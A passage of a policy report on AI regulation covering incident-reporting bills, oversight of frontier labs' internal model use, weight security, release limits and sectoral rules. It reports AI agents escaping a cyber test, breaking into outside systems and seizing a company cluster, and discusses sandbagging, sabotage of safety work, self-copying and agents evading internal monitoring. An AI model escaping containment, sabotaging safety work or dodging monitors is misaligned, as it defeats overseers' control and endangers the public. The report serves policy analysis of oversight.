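The July text covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Officials may raise that threshold but not lower it, even though they must consider improvements in algorithms. As training gets more efficient, a model as dangerous as today's largest could therefore soon fall outside the law.

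Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) avoids this problem because the Commerce Department would choose the covered models by their capabilities or other thresholds. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) quotes Moran as wanting the government to have "the information needed to act quickly". Under the bill, a developer would have to report that its model could seriously help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, even if nobody had used it that way. It would also have to report a near miss if only luck, or something else outside its safeguards, had prevented serious harm.

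This is the only one of the six rules under which research automation itself triggers a report. But the model must have shown the ability "when unprompted", and the developer must believe the consequences for national security or public safety could be serious. AI systems in frontier laboratories mostly do research because someone has told them to, so a company could hand almost all of its research to AI and argue, fairly plausibly, that it had nothing to report. Deleting "when unprompted" would fix this.

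Neither bill had become law by December 2026. Moran's bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 25 June (LegiScan, *AI Incident Reporting Act*, 2026), and the other followed on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 would have to be reintroduced.

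But the politics have changed since July. The original FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing their own rules on incident reporting and catastrophic-risk transparency. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the bill's leading Democratic sponsor, lists SB 53, RAISE and an Illinois law as targets. By 4 December, Trahan had a revised version. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count it as one of three serious frontier bills, none of which overrides stronger state laws. That removes one of the main drawbacks of a federal law, the risk that a weak national standard would replace better state ones.

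### The July 2026 escape

The OpenAI models that escaped from a cyber test and broke into Hugging Face also took over one of the company's own computing clusters. IFP concludes that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose any of this.

California's definitions explain most of that conclusion. Loss of control counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a cyberattack counts only if the damage reaches the catastrophic scale. A model deceiving its developer counts even if no one is hurt, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, which the company is the first to judge. The compute threshold may have been another gap, as Sam McCandlish argued.

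The July text of the FRONTIER Act would probably have covered the escape if the models had used more than 10²⁶ operations, because loss of control is enough on its own. The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover a model that gains unauthorised access to other systems, but it exempts behaviour that a developer saw only because it ran a test designed to bring that behaviour out. OpenAI was testing hacking skills, so its lawyers could have claimed this exemption. I think the claim should fail, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking inside the environment, not escape from it. Still, a seven-day deadline leaves little time to settle a legal dispute over a test's purpose.

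It is doubtful that the EU code applied to this case, because the AI Act's duties apply to models on the EU market and these models were unreleased. The code's five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches would otherwise seem to fit the case closely.

OpenAI therefore disclosed the incident without a clear legal duty to do so, which is to its credit, though an outside victim might have gone public first. If the agents had stopped after taking over OpenAI's own cluster, nobody outside the company would have had a reason to ask questions. On the research-led account, this kind of failure is the most worrying. Whether the FRONTIER Act would cover it depends on whether "loss of control" includes a model that breaks its limits but stays on the company's computers, and the July text does not define the phrase. In August, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment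 language to FRONTIER Act* that one of the bill's sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, was pushing to add language on containing models. That language would be a good place to settle the question.

Neither bill would require a developer to tell an organisation that the developer's model had broken into its systems, though the organisation needs to know sooner than the Commerce Department does.

### One form for both accounts

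A government could use a single form to collect most of the information it needs, whether research labs or wide deployment lead the transformation, as long as people other than frontier developers can also fill it in.

| Field | Use if research labs lead | Use if wide deployment leads |
|---|---|---|
| Who is reporting | Staff can report what their company left out | Most reports will come from hospitals, employers and users |
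| Model and version | Shows whether an unreleased model was involved | Links failures at different sites to one product |
| Where the model was running | Essential, to separate internal use from tests and products | Some |
| What it had access to, and which outside systems it reached | Essential | Useful for office agents |
| Whether it was doing AI research, and with how much supervision | Essential | Little |
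| Time until someone noticed | Shows whether monitoring works | Shows whether staff check the tool's output |
| Field of use, and who was harmed | Little | Essential |
| Number of uses and number of errors | Little | Essential |
| What stopped it from being worse | Essential | Essential |

Everyone filing a report would fill in a short common section covering the reporter, the model, the dates, what happened and what limited the damage. They would then fill in one of two further pages, depending on where the model was running. A developer reporting on its own internal use would answer questions about access, supervision and research, and say whether it had told the owners of any outside system that the model reached. A hospital or an employer would answer questions about the people affected. One office would receive every form, give it a case number and pass workplace cases to the regulator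 for that field. If the research-led account turned out to be wrong, the internal-use page would stay mostly empty, but including it would have taken little effort.

Of the rows in the table, existing rules neglect uses and errors most. The sepsis tool that missed two thirds of cases would miss about 200 at a hospital with 300 sepsis patients a year. Each miss would look like an ordinary hard diagnosis, and no doctor would think of it as an AI incident. Because the failure is visible only in the rate, hospitals and other large users should report counts of uses and errors every few months, and save individual reports for sudden or severe events.

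Deadlines should differ too. A laboratory that has lost control of its agents should send a first report within 72 hours, even if much is still unknown, and add to it later. Both the EU code and Moran's bill allow such follow-up reports. For a hiring tool that rejects too many older applicants, a careful report after a month is more useful than a hurried one after three days.

The main drawback of letting every user of AI file incident reports is volume. The Food and Drug Administration receives more than two million reports a year about medical devices, and an open form for AI could attract a similar number. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, any member of the public could file a confidential report, but the government would have to review only the developers' reports. That limit is reasonable if the important events happen in a few laboratories. If wide deployment leads the transformation,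 most of the useful information would be in the public's reports, which nobody would have to review, so the office receiving them would need staff to group similar complaints and look for patterns.

### Mandates and informal sharing

Compulsory reporting could also make a government lose information it gets now. Toner and colleagues describe a workshop run by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, where some participants who had worked in government praised how willingly frontier developers share information informally. Strict legal requirements could make companies more careful, for example by giving legal teams more say over what they share. Laws are also slow to change, so companies might have to keep reporting figures that mattered when the law was written but no longer do.

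CSET's report suggests two tiers of disclosure, in which the government gets detailed, sensitive information privately and the public gets more general reporting. Officials could also rely on softer methods where possible, such as informal requests and invited testimony. The workshop did not settle how much disclosure should be compulsory.

The worry is plausible, but it rests on what a few experienced people said at one meeting in 2025. After SB 53 took effect in January 2026, OpenAI still disclosed the July escape and Anthropic still published figures on how it divides its compute. Those disclosures were public, though, and the people at the meeting were talking about private conversations, which outsiders can't count. Informal sharing also depends on officials whom the companies know and trust. The American testing centre has lost two directors this year, so some of those relationships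 may be gone whatever Congress does.

Voluntary systems have a more basic weakness, because the company with the worst incident has the strongest reason to keep quiet. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto et al., 2024) proposed a voluntary national hub where AI companies could report failures and security breaches. Two years later, both House bills would make reporting compulsory, and after July it is hard to argue against this.

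IFP wants Congress to require disclosure about risk management and incidents, along with the documents that describe how a company intends its models to behave. It would keep disclosure of research automation metrics voluntary and rely on employees and industry bodies to push for openness. It thinks companies could share these metrics without much harm because the leading developers in the United States and China probably already know most of the industry-wide technical figures. IFP generally prefers publication, but it accepts that some sensitive information should go only to the government, and it thinks the two House bills would be effective at getting incidents reported to officials. The FRONTIER Act already has something like two tiers, since large developers would publish their frameworks and audit summaries but report incidents confidentially. Lawmakers could add a public account of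 each incident once the developer has fixed the weakness.

Moran's bill addresses companies' caution about reporting by limiting how reports can be used. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer, and no federal, state or local government could use its contents to regulate the company or take enforcement action, except to enforce the reporting duty itself. A prosecutor who found the same facts independently could still use them. American aviation has a similar arrangement. Pilots report near misses to NASA, and the regulator normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it promptly.

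Pilots mostly report small mistakes, but an AI company might report that it has lost control of its models. The protection is harder to defend in that case, because the report might be the best reason to regulate the company. The bill lets agencies use the information to prevent a risk to public safety, but courts would have to decide which uses count as preventing a risk and which as regulating the company. A narrower rule would keep reports from being used in private lawsuits or to penalize honest mistakes, while still letting officials use them to write better rules.

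### When the conduct is dangerous but legal

How much a company's report reveals depends on how candid the company is. Toner and colleagues point out that most whistleblower protections focus on illegal conduct, so an employee of a frontier developer may stay silent about something very dangerous that no law forbids. Few laws cover AI research, so much of what could go wrong there would break no law.

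SB 53 goes further than most laws by protecting whistleblowers who have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if those activities are legal. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But the protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the computing cluster may not qualify, even though they might be the first to notice agents taking it over.

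Suppose an OpenAI engineer had known about the July escape and feared that the company would hide it. If, as IFP concludes, OpenAI had no duty to disclose the escape, reporting it to the state would not have revealed a violation of the law. The engineer would have needed to be in the protected group and to show reasonable cause to believe the danger was catastrophic, even though no one had been hurt. A lawyer could make that case, but few people would want to risk their job on it.

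New York's general labour law is broader in that it protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the danger is not catastrophic. The EU's whistleblower directive covers breaches of EU law, including the AI Act, so it gives little protection to someone worried about lawful internal research.

At the federal level, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill from May 2025, would protect people who report violations of the law, AI security weaknesses, or dangers to public safety, public health or national security. IFP supports it. It would fill a gap in the other two bills, since Moran's has no whistleblower protection and the summary of the July FRONTIER Act lists none. The FRONTIER Act would still let anyone send the government a confidential report, but without protection against dismissal, the people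 who know most would risk losing their jobs by doing so.

A good rule would cover all employees and contractors, and would protect anyone who reports a reasonable belief in serious danger, even if the conduct was legal and the belief turned out to be wrong. A secure channel to a named government office would address most of the usual concern about leaked trade secrets. False alarms, the other common objection, would take up some of the investigators' time, but that matters little compared with missing another incident like the one in July. If wide deployment leads the transformation, the same protection should extend to staff at the hospitals and firms that use AI, because a nurse is more likely than the software's maker to notice that the software keeps missing sick patients.

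### What news reports miss

Until compulsory reports become available, researchers count AI incidents mostly from the news. In the AI Incident Database, the best-known collection, volunteers submit articles and editors group them into incidents. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development runs a monitor that searches news stories automatically. Both help researchers find examples and see what kinds of harm occur.

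Incident databases that rely on press reports are poor guides to how often harm occurs. Journalists cover failures that are vivid, public and easy to explain, such as a fake video of a politician or a crash involving a self-driving car. They are less likely to cover a benefits office that wrongly turns down a few more applicants each week, and the applicants may not know that software was involved. Near misses almost never reach the press. Failures inside laboratories reach it only if the company or a victim discloses them, so these databases are weakest on the events that matter most if research labs lead the transformation.

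A rising count is also hard to interpret. If recorded incidents doubled in a year while the use of AI tripled, harm per use would have fallen by a third. The count could double just because more journalists covered AI, with no change in harm. To tell these apart, a government needs to know how often people use a system as well as how often it fails. Newspapers rarely have either number, but hospitals, employers and developers do, so the form should ask them for both.

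## Oversight of AI companies' internal work

Incident reports reach officials only after something has gone wrong. A government could also intervene earlier, in a frontier developer's decisions about its own models: whether staff may start using a new model, how closely people check the research it does, how well the company guards its files, and who outside the company can have the model. For now, the company makes nearly all of these decisions alone.

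| Instrument | What goes in | Who decides now | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before internal use | Tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and a list of what it will have access to | The company | The model's first use by staff, or some of its permissions |
| Human review of automated research | Code, training data, experiment results and records of compute use | The company's researchers and managers | An experiment, a training run or an agent's access |
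| Weight security | Access lists, monitoring and simulated break-ins | The company's security staff | Theft by outsiders or staff, or a model copying itself out |
| Release limits | Test results from the company or an outside evaluator | The company, and occasionally the government | Sales, downloads or access for some customers |

### Risk assessment before internal use

Anthropic's staff had access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend that companies assess a substantially more capable or riskier model when they first use it internally. Such a model may be able to edit the company's code and reach its training systems. Staff also use "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safety filters.

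The proposed assessment is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough to use. It covers the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm, for the model and for employees who might misuse or steal it. Evidence about means shows whether the model could do serious harm without anyone noticing, and this evidence becomes less reassuring with each new generation of models. Opportunity depends on permissions and monitoring, which a company can trust only if it keeps trying to defeat them. Delaney and colleagues expect motive to matter most in the long run, but if models can tell when they are being tested, their motives are hard to establish.

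If something undermined the safety case, the company would have 14 days to send the regulator a new one. Otherwise it would report every three months. The standard for acceptable risk is fairly loose, since a company only has to show that internal use adds little to the risk from systems already available to the public. As public models become more dangerous, that standard lets companies take more risk with internal ones.

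Company assessments can also be brief or poorly supported. Anthropic's review before Mythos Preview's internal use took 24 hours, according to Delaney and colleagues. It included a check for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought too small and crude to reveal much about overall risk. METR also objected that the argument overlooked that AI might speed up research substantially before it could do all of it. An outside reviewer can publish such criticism but cannot stop a company from using a model.

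State law adds little oversight. Under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, a large developer must review its safeguards before deciding to "use [a model] extensively internally". *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that neither law defines "extensively". The company also decides which changes are big enough to disclose. Suppose it assesses a model in January, then retrains it and connects it to new tools every day in February. By March the model could be very different, though no single change was big enough to disclose. The regulator would get a quarterly summary and have no independent way to check it. Both laws hold a company to its own safety plan but set no minimum standard for the plan, so a developer could comply by writing a weak plan and following it.

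Other dangerous industries are regulated differently. Kwon and Casper note that American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and that drug companies submit trial protocols before testing starts. For AI, a legislature could define extensive internal use of a new model with a number, such as the share of research compute that the model's agents consume. The developer would have to notify the regulator before passing that figure, and the regulator could hold the model back for a fixed number of days. Companies could also do some of the checking themselves. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) explains that Europe's code of practice already requires signatories to make someone responsible for assessing their risk controls and to report the results to the board. But if the regulator is worried about the board itself, an auditor who reports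 only to the board cannot help.

### Human review of automated research

In 2024 a group of international scientists proposed as a red line that no AI system should improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. They did not specify what approval would involve. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), written after a two-day workshop with 20 participants, tries to do so with two thresholds and four recommendations. Clymer, Duan and their colleagues come from American, Canadian and Chinese institutions, among others.

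A company crosses the first threshold when AI agents automate most of its internal research and engineering, meaning that giving up the agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's November estimate that capabilities at Anthropic have recently advanced about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because AI is doing research. On those figures, giving up AI would reduce Anthropic's current pace by between a quarter and a half. Laying off half the staff would probably reduce it by less than half, since those who remained would keep the agents and the chips. Anthropic may therefore be close to the first threshold or past it, though METR's range for the speed-up is wide, from 1.3 to 3 times.

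Clymer and colleagues worry about two dangers at this stage. The first is sabotage of safety work. A misaligned agent could slip dangerous goals into the training data it writes, falsify a safety experiment, or overlook bad behaviour when grading another model. The second is unauthorised internal deployment, in which agents use chips meant for experiments to look for ways around their monitors or to copy themselves elsewhere. In July, agents at OpenAI escaped and took over one of the company's own clusters, which showed that the second danger is real.

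The first recommendation is that a developer's staff should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how its models are trained, tested and judged safe, even if agents do the work, and should not let AI assess the safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust it. The second is that developers should be able to detect agents that badly misuse compute, for example by starting a training run that nobody approved. Limits on the compute for each experiment would help, as would a plan for cutting off or shutting down suspicious agents. These defences have to work against agents that are trying to beat them, but METR reported in October 2026 that it had found several ways for an agent to avoid one leading company's internal monitoring.

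Overseeing this work is difficult because checking it takes a lot of time. At a workshop described by Toner and colleagues, an employee of a frontier developer said he had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand new reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models train. Checking them at one hour each would take half a working year. Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, cites OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute spent running internal coding models rose 100-fold in six months. She expects people to end up reading AI-written summaries of work they can't follow, and concludes that the government should regulate the few companies doing this.

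Staff already cannot review everything, so the focus on "safety-critical details" is important. They could leave most of the code to agents and concentrate on what shapes the next model's behaviour, such as its training data, the rewards it learns from and the tests used to decide whether it is safe. A regulator could require a named person to approve changes to those parts and could check a random sample of the approvals. This would slow research somewhat, which competing companies will dislike. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* accepts that securing and monitoring AI systems would matter much more if those systems could fully build their successors.

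### Security for model weights

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Clymer and colleagues think theft becomes much more dangerous after their second threshold. At that point, AI agents with little compute and the help of a handful of people with ordinary technical skills could, within about a year, become capable of disrupting key government institutions or killing tens of millions of people.

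"Little compute" here means anything under 100 times what leading developers use to train a model. No criminal gang could obtain that much. A model could therefore cross the threshold when only a state or a rival company could exploit a stolen copy, so how much security it needs depends on how far below the limit the required compute is.

Clymer and colleagues recommend that companies at this stage have security that can stop a model from copying itself to outside computers and stop well-funded attackers from stealing it, even if employees help them. They also recommend that companies quickly tell their home government about new catastrophic risks. Defending against the best attackers would take years of work and go far beyond what the laboratories were doing in 2025. Clymer and colleagues estimate that most of the safety practices they discuss need more than two years of preparation, so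 a company that began immediately would not be ready until 2027.

Regulators have to be careful about what they ask companies to publish about their internal work. Delaney and colleagues propose describing a company's defences against insiders in a confidential annex, because details of who has access and how the company monitors them would help a thief.

### Limits on release

Anthropic chose to release Mythos Preview only to a small group of cybersecurity partners because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself. The American government has since restricted the deployment of Claude Mythos as well. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft from September would give the government a general power to intervene in this way, impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws.

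A rule that applies only at release can miss the most important use of a model. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from 2025, would forbid companies from deploying advanced models unless they comply with a government evaluation programme. But it defines "deploy" as giving access to someone outside the company. Kwon and Casper conclude that a developer could run a powerful model internally for years without anyone detecting the violation, unless an employee spoke up. Companies may have commercial reasons to keep models internal anyway. Delaney and colleagues expect them to become less willing to release models that speed up AI research, since a release would help their competitors. A strict release rule that doesn't cover internal use would give them another reason to delay release.

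Release limits also impose a greater burden than the other instruments. A risk assessment or stronger security for the model weights mostly burdens the developer, but a release limit takes a useful tool away from doctors, small firms and people defending computer networks, almost all of whom would have used it well.

### Few sites and late releases

Oversight of AI companies' internal work is most valuable if research labs lead the transformation. A handful of companies would then hold the systems that matter, and a regulator with a few dozen good engineers could supervise them. Oversight that began only at release would come too late. If progress were ten times faster than today, a six-week internal period like Mythos Preview's would bring as much progress as more than a year does now. The company might also never release the model.

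Rules on companies' internal work can also address misuse by the people in charge, which product rules do not cover. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) raises the concern that, without outside oversight, insiders could misuse a highly capable system or concentrate power in their own hands. Rules on human review offer little protection if the person approving the research plans to misuse it. A regulator would need to know who can use the strongest model, and for what.

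Release limits are least suited to a transformation led by research labs. They apply only at the end of development, when the most dangerous stage may already have passed, and companies may not want to release their models anyway. Securing model weights would help more, because someone who stole them could run the same research loop without the developer's safeguards.

### How far behind open-weight models are

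If wide deployment leads the transformation, much of the harm will depend on thousands of deployers and on models that anyone can download, so supervising three or four laboratories will miss most of what goes wrong. Developers can't recall an open-weight model once people have copied it. In this case, the effect of limiting a model's release or securing its weights depends largely on how soon an open-weight model can do the same things.

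Recent estimates put open-weight models months behind the best closed ones. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match the closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the lag at about 4.4 months in September, using METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a longer gap in cybersecurity. The cyber figure is the relevant one for a government deciding whether to restrict a model capable of hacking.

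These estimates compare released models. If a company uses its best model internally for six weeks before releasing it, open-weight models are about four and a half months behind that model, even by Raschka's shorter estimate.

People use open-weight models on a large scale too. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged that the Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. They noted that Fireworks, which hosts models for others, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (small pieces of text) a day in August, twice the volume on OpenAI's developer service at the end of March. A hosting company can at least watch for abuse, which nobody does when people run their own copies.

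Toner and colleagues suggest that highly automated research could widen this lag, because companies would use their improving models internally while everyone else worked with older ones. Suppose open-weight models are three months behind, and closed developers double their pace while open developers continue as before. After a year, the open models would be seven and a half months behind, and the gap would equal 15 months of progress at the old pace. Distillation would also help open developers less if the strongest models stayed private.

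By September, there was little sign of a widening gap between open and closed models. According to Mozilla's figures, the length of task that open models can do was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models, so the gap between released models had been closing. A company's private lead could still grow through unreleased models, which this comparison doesn't cover.

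### One chokepoint or time to prepare

Narayanan and Kapoor, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argue that release limits are brittle because they depend on a single chokepoint, the few companies with the best models. They compare this with nuclear weapons, which require enriched uranium, a physical material that inspectors can control. Even those controls required a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. The techniques for building AI, by contrast, are widely known, and a rival state can match the leading models within months.

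Second, they argue that the controls would have to escalate. Restricting the leading companies achieves little if people can download similar models, so a government serious about control would also need to restrict open-weight models. It might then license paid access to capable models and control what researchers may publish. Narayanan and Kapoor challenge supporters of release limits to say where they would stop. A single breakthrough that made training much cheaper could defeat the whole system, and a country that had neglected its other defences would then suffer more.

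Release limits carry a real risk of escalating government control, but escalation is not inevitable. The American government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action later undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. A 1995 bill would have criminalised distributing bomb-making information online, but Congress eventually passed a narrower version. Mozilla reports that the government also debated a ban on open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Narayanan and Kapoor's example of dynamite is better evidence of escalation, since the surveillance powers that followed its use by terrorists expanded and lasted.

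The best reply is that a delay of a few months can be valuable. Clymer and colleagues argue that slowing the spread of dangerous capabilities gives people time to establish safety practices before more companies reach the frontier. Narayanan and Kapoor accept a version of this, since they think voluntary testing before release, if done well, could give defenders more time to prepare. The two sides disagree mainly about how much a delay is worth and what it leads to.

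How much a limit on releasing a model helps defenders depends on who they are. A software company that gets a model capable of hacking six months before criminals do can use it to find and fix many of its own flaws. A school district that replaces its computers every five years will barely benefit from the delay. A release limit therefore makes sense if the government gives defenders early access and money to use it, and if the limit ends once open-weight models have the same ability, since after that it only hinders people who obey it.

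The argument that release limits delay the spread of capabilities by only a few months also depends on which account is right. If automated research widens the gap between leading closed models and open ones, a release limit could cause a delay of a year or more, and rules that assume open models follow closely behind would fail. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strongest if the future unfolds as they expect.

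### What remains useful if deployment leads

If a clinic downloads an open-weight model, adapts it badly and misses cancers, neither internal review at OpenAI or Anthropic nor better security for those companies' weights would have prevented the harm. Weight security in particular loses much of its value, because stealing a model gives a thief only a few months' lead.

Even if transformation comes through wide deployment, frontier developers would still run agents for millions of people, and a mistake in one model can reach all of them at once. If an internal assessment finds that a model deletes files when it gets stuck, the company can fix the problem before it affects customers. Sabotage during training would also spread to every office that uses the model. Software that catches a company's own agents misusing its servers can help customers monitor their agents too. These benefits justify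 moderate internal oversight even for someone who doubts that AI will ever automate its own research.

In the worked example, lab oversight scored only 1 point if wide deployment led the transformation. Assessments and human review would probably do somewhat better, because companies need reliable products anyway. An open-ended limit on release could be worse than no limit, because AI's benefits would then come from getting good models into ordinary workplaces.

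### Models that a law cannot reach

Even a well-designed rule on companies' internal work applies only where a government has jurisdiction. For example, Toner and colleagues see a gap in the EU AI Act for internal use outside the EU. The Act probably does cover the same use inside the EU. Kwon and Casper explain that when a company supplies an AI system "for own use", the Act counts this as putting the system into service. They think the Act's research exemption is too narrow to cover using AI to develop commercial models.

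The leading American companies do most of their research in the United States, so the EU would have to rely on access to its market for leverage over them. Its code of practice already asks signatories to describe how they have used a model to develop or test other models, but the detailed reports containing this information are due when a company places the model on the market. Kwon and Casper find that when a model stays inside the company, European regulators mainly get a high-level description of the company's safety process.

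New York's law applies to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. California can regulate the companies based there, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Neither state can regulate internal work at the Chinese companies that make many of the best open-weight models. Toner and colleagues suggest that the United States and its allies consider using their intelligence services to learn how far foreign developers have automated research.

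## Rules for sectors and uses, and public defences against misuse

Sectoral rules work through the regulators of each sector, so they apply regardless of who built a model or where. If a clinic downloads an open-weight model and misses cancers with it, supervisors of OpenAI or Anthropic have no authority over the clinic, but a health regulator does.

Regulators can easily apply a rule for a sector or use when there is a product or use they can describe, an organisation that answers for it, people it affects, and officials who already know the field. In hiring, these are the software that ranks CVs, the employer who relies on the ranking, the applicants, and the agency that enforces discrimination law.

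### One eye test and its regulator

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye, and it can blind people with diabetes if nobody catches it in time. The IDx-DR software looks for this damage in photographs that staff take at an ordinary doctor's surgery. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed its sale in April 2018, and Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces the agency's reasoning.

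The FDA defined the use narrowly. Doctors may use the software only for adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and only with one model of camera. The manufacturer, IDx, had to show that the software worked, and the label has to warn that it does not look for other eye diseases, such as glaucoma.

IDx tested the software on 900 patients at 10 primary care sites. The staff who took the photographs had never done eye imaging and got four hours of training. Specialists judged the same patients from better images, without knowing what the software had found. The software caught 173 of the 198 patients with the disease, or 87.4%, against a threshold of 85%. It correctly cleared 89.5% of the patients without the disease, against a threshold of 82.5%.

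The FDA decided 89 days after IDx filed. Its conditions apply to anyone who later sells the same kind of software. The eCFR, the online edition of American federal regulations, defines this software by its function, which is evaluating images of the eye to screen for disease. Sellers need clinical data, a training programme and a protocol specifying how large a change to the software requires a new filing.

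That protocol matters because software changes often and new filings take a long time to clear. The FDA took 269 days to clear version 2.3, three times as long as the original.

Clearance also establishes less than patients might assume. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) could link only 34 of the AI devices that the FDA had cleared by December 2025 to a registered prospective trial. Three had evidence on outcomes that matter to patients, such as deaths or readmissions. IDx's own trial measured whether the software found the disease, not whether fewer people went blind. Even an expert regulator can require the wrong evidence, though the FDA has the power to require better evidence.

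### Chatbots without a stated purpose

The FDA mostly decides whether software is a medical device by the purpose its maker intends. A general-purpose model can do thousands of tasks, and its maker may not market it for any of them, so a doctor's use of ChatGPT to ask about a diagnosis falls largely outside the system that approved the single-purpose eye test IDx-DR. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper asking the public how it should assess the risk of devices that use generative AI, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). Binding requirements are probably still some way off.

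Responsibility for medical AI is also in dispute. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing care providers are lobbying the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, on the grounds that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. Makers are best equipped to evaluate the model itself, but not how it performs in hospitals. The sepsis tool did well in its maker's tests and badly in hospitals, and only the hospitals could have noticed. A sensible split would make the developer responsible for the performance it advertises, and the hospital responsible for using the tool as intended and counting its errors.

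### Europe's high-risk duties in December 2026

The EU AI Act tries to cover many fields with one law. It lists high-risk uses, and the European Commission's *AI Act* gives exam scoring, CV sorting, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery as examples. Suppliers of these systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep technical records and design for human oversight. An employer who uses CV-sorting software must tell applicants about it and assign a competent person to oversee it.

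As of December 2026, none of these duties applies. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the duties were due to start.

| Part of the AI Act | Example | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Eight banned practices | Social scoring | February 2025 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | Notifying the Commission of the most capable ones | August 2025 |
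| Ban on AI that makes intimate images without consent | "Nudification" apps | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses | CV sorting, credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | Medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The main reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. Under the law, a company that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply. Without standards, each company must work out for itself what a phrase like "appropriate accuracy" means. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission requested standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one, on quality management, in October 2026. Many countries were also late in setting up the authorities that would enforce the rules. According to the regulation itself, the burden on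 companies was heavier than expected.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the new regulation mostly gave Brussels more time. That is fair for most companies, but the regulation changes more than the dates. The AI requirements for machinery will move into the existing machinery law. Medical device makers asked for the same treatment but did not get it. They will have to satisfy both the device rules and the AI Act, as Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains. The Commission can remove duplicate duties and has until August 2027 to specify which.

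The transitional rules give suppliers a reason not to improve old systems. A supplier that sold even one unit of a system before the start date can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. A company with an old CV-sorting tool could avoid the rules by leaving it unchanged, while a competitor that replaced a biased tool with a better one would have to comply in full. This would matter little for lifts, but AI systems improve every few months, so the exemption could keep worse products on the market.

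### Why sectoral rules do little inside a laboratory

Sectoral rules matter most if wide deployment leads the transformation. Harm would then come from many organisations making different mistakes, and bank supervisors and hospital inspectors would each recognise some that a general AI regulator would miss. These officials can already inspect, fine and order recalls. Because sectoral rules apply to how AI is used, they cover open-weight models as easily as closed ones.

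Now suppose the change stays inside a frontier developer, where agents design experiments and train the next model. No product is on sale, and the only stated purpose is research. The same company is developer and deployer, and no patient or job applicant is involved. No existing regulator specialises in AI research, and none of the Act's high-risk categories covers automating it. Officials could enforce every sectoral rule perfectly and never learn that the research had sped up tenfold, which is why the worked example gave sectoral rules 1 point in this case and 8 in the other.

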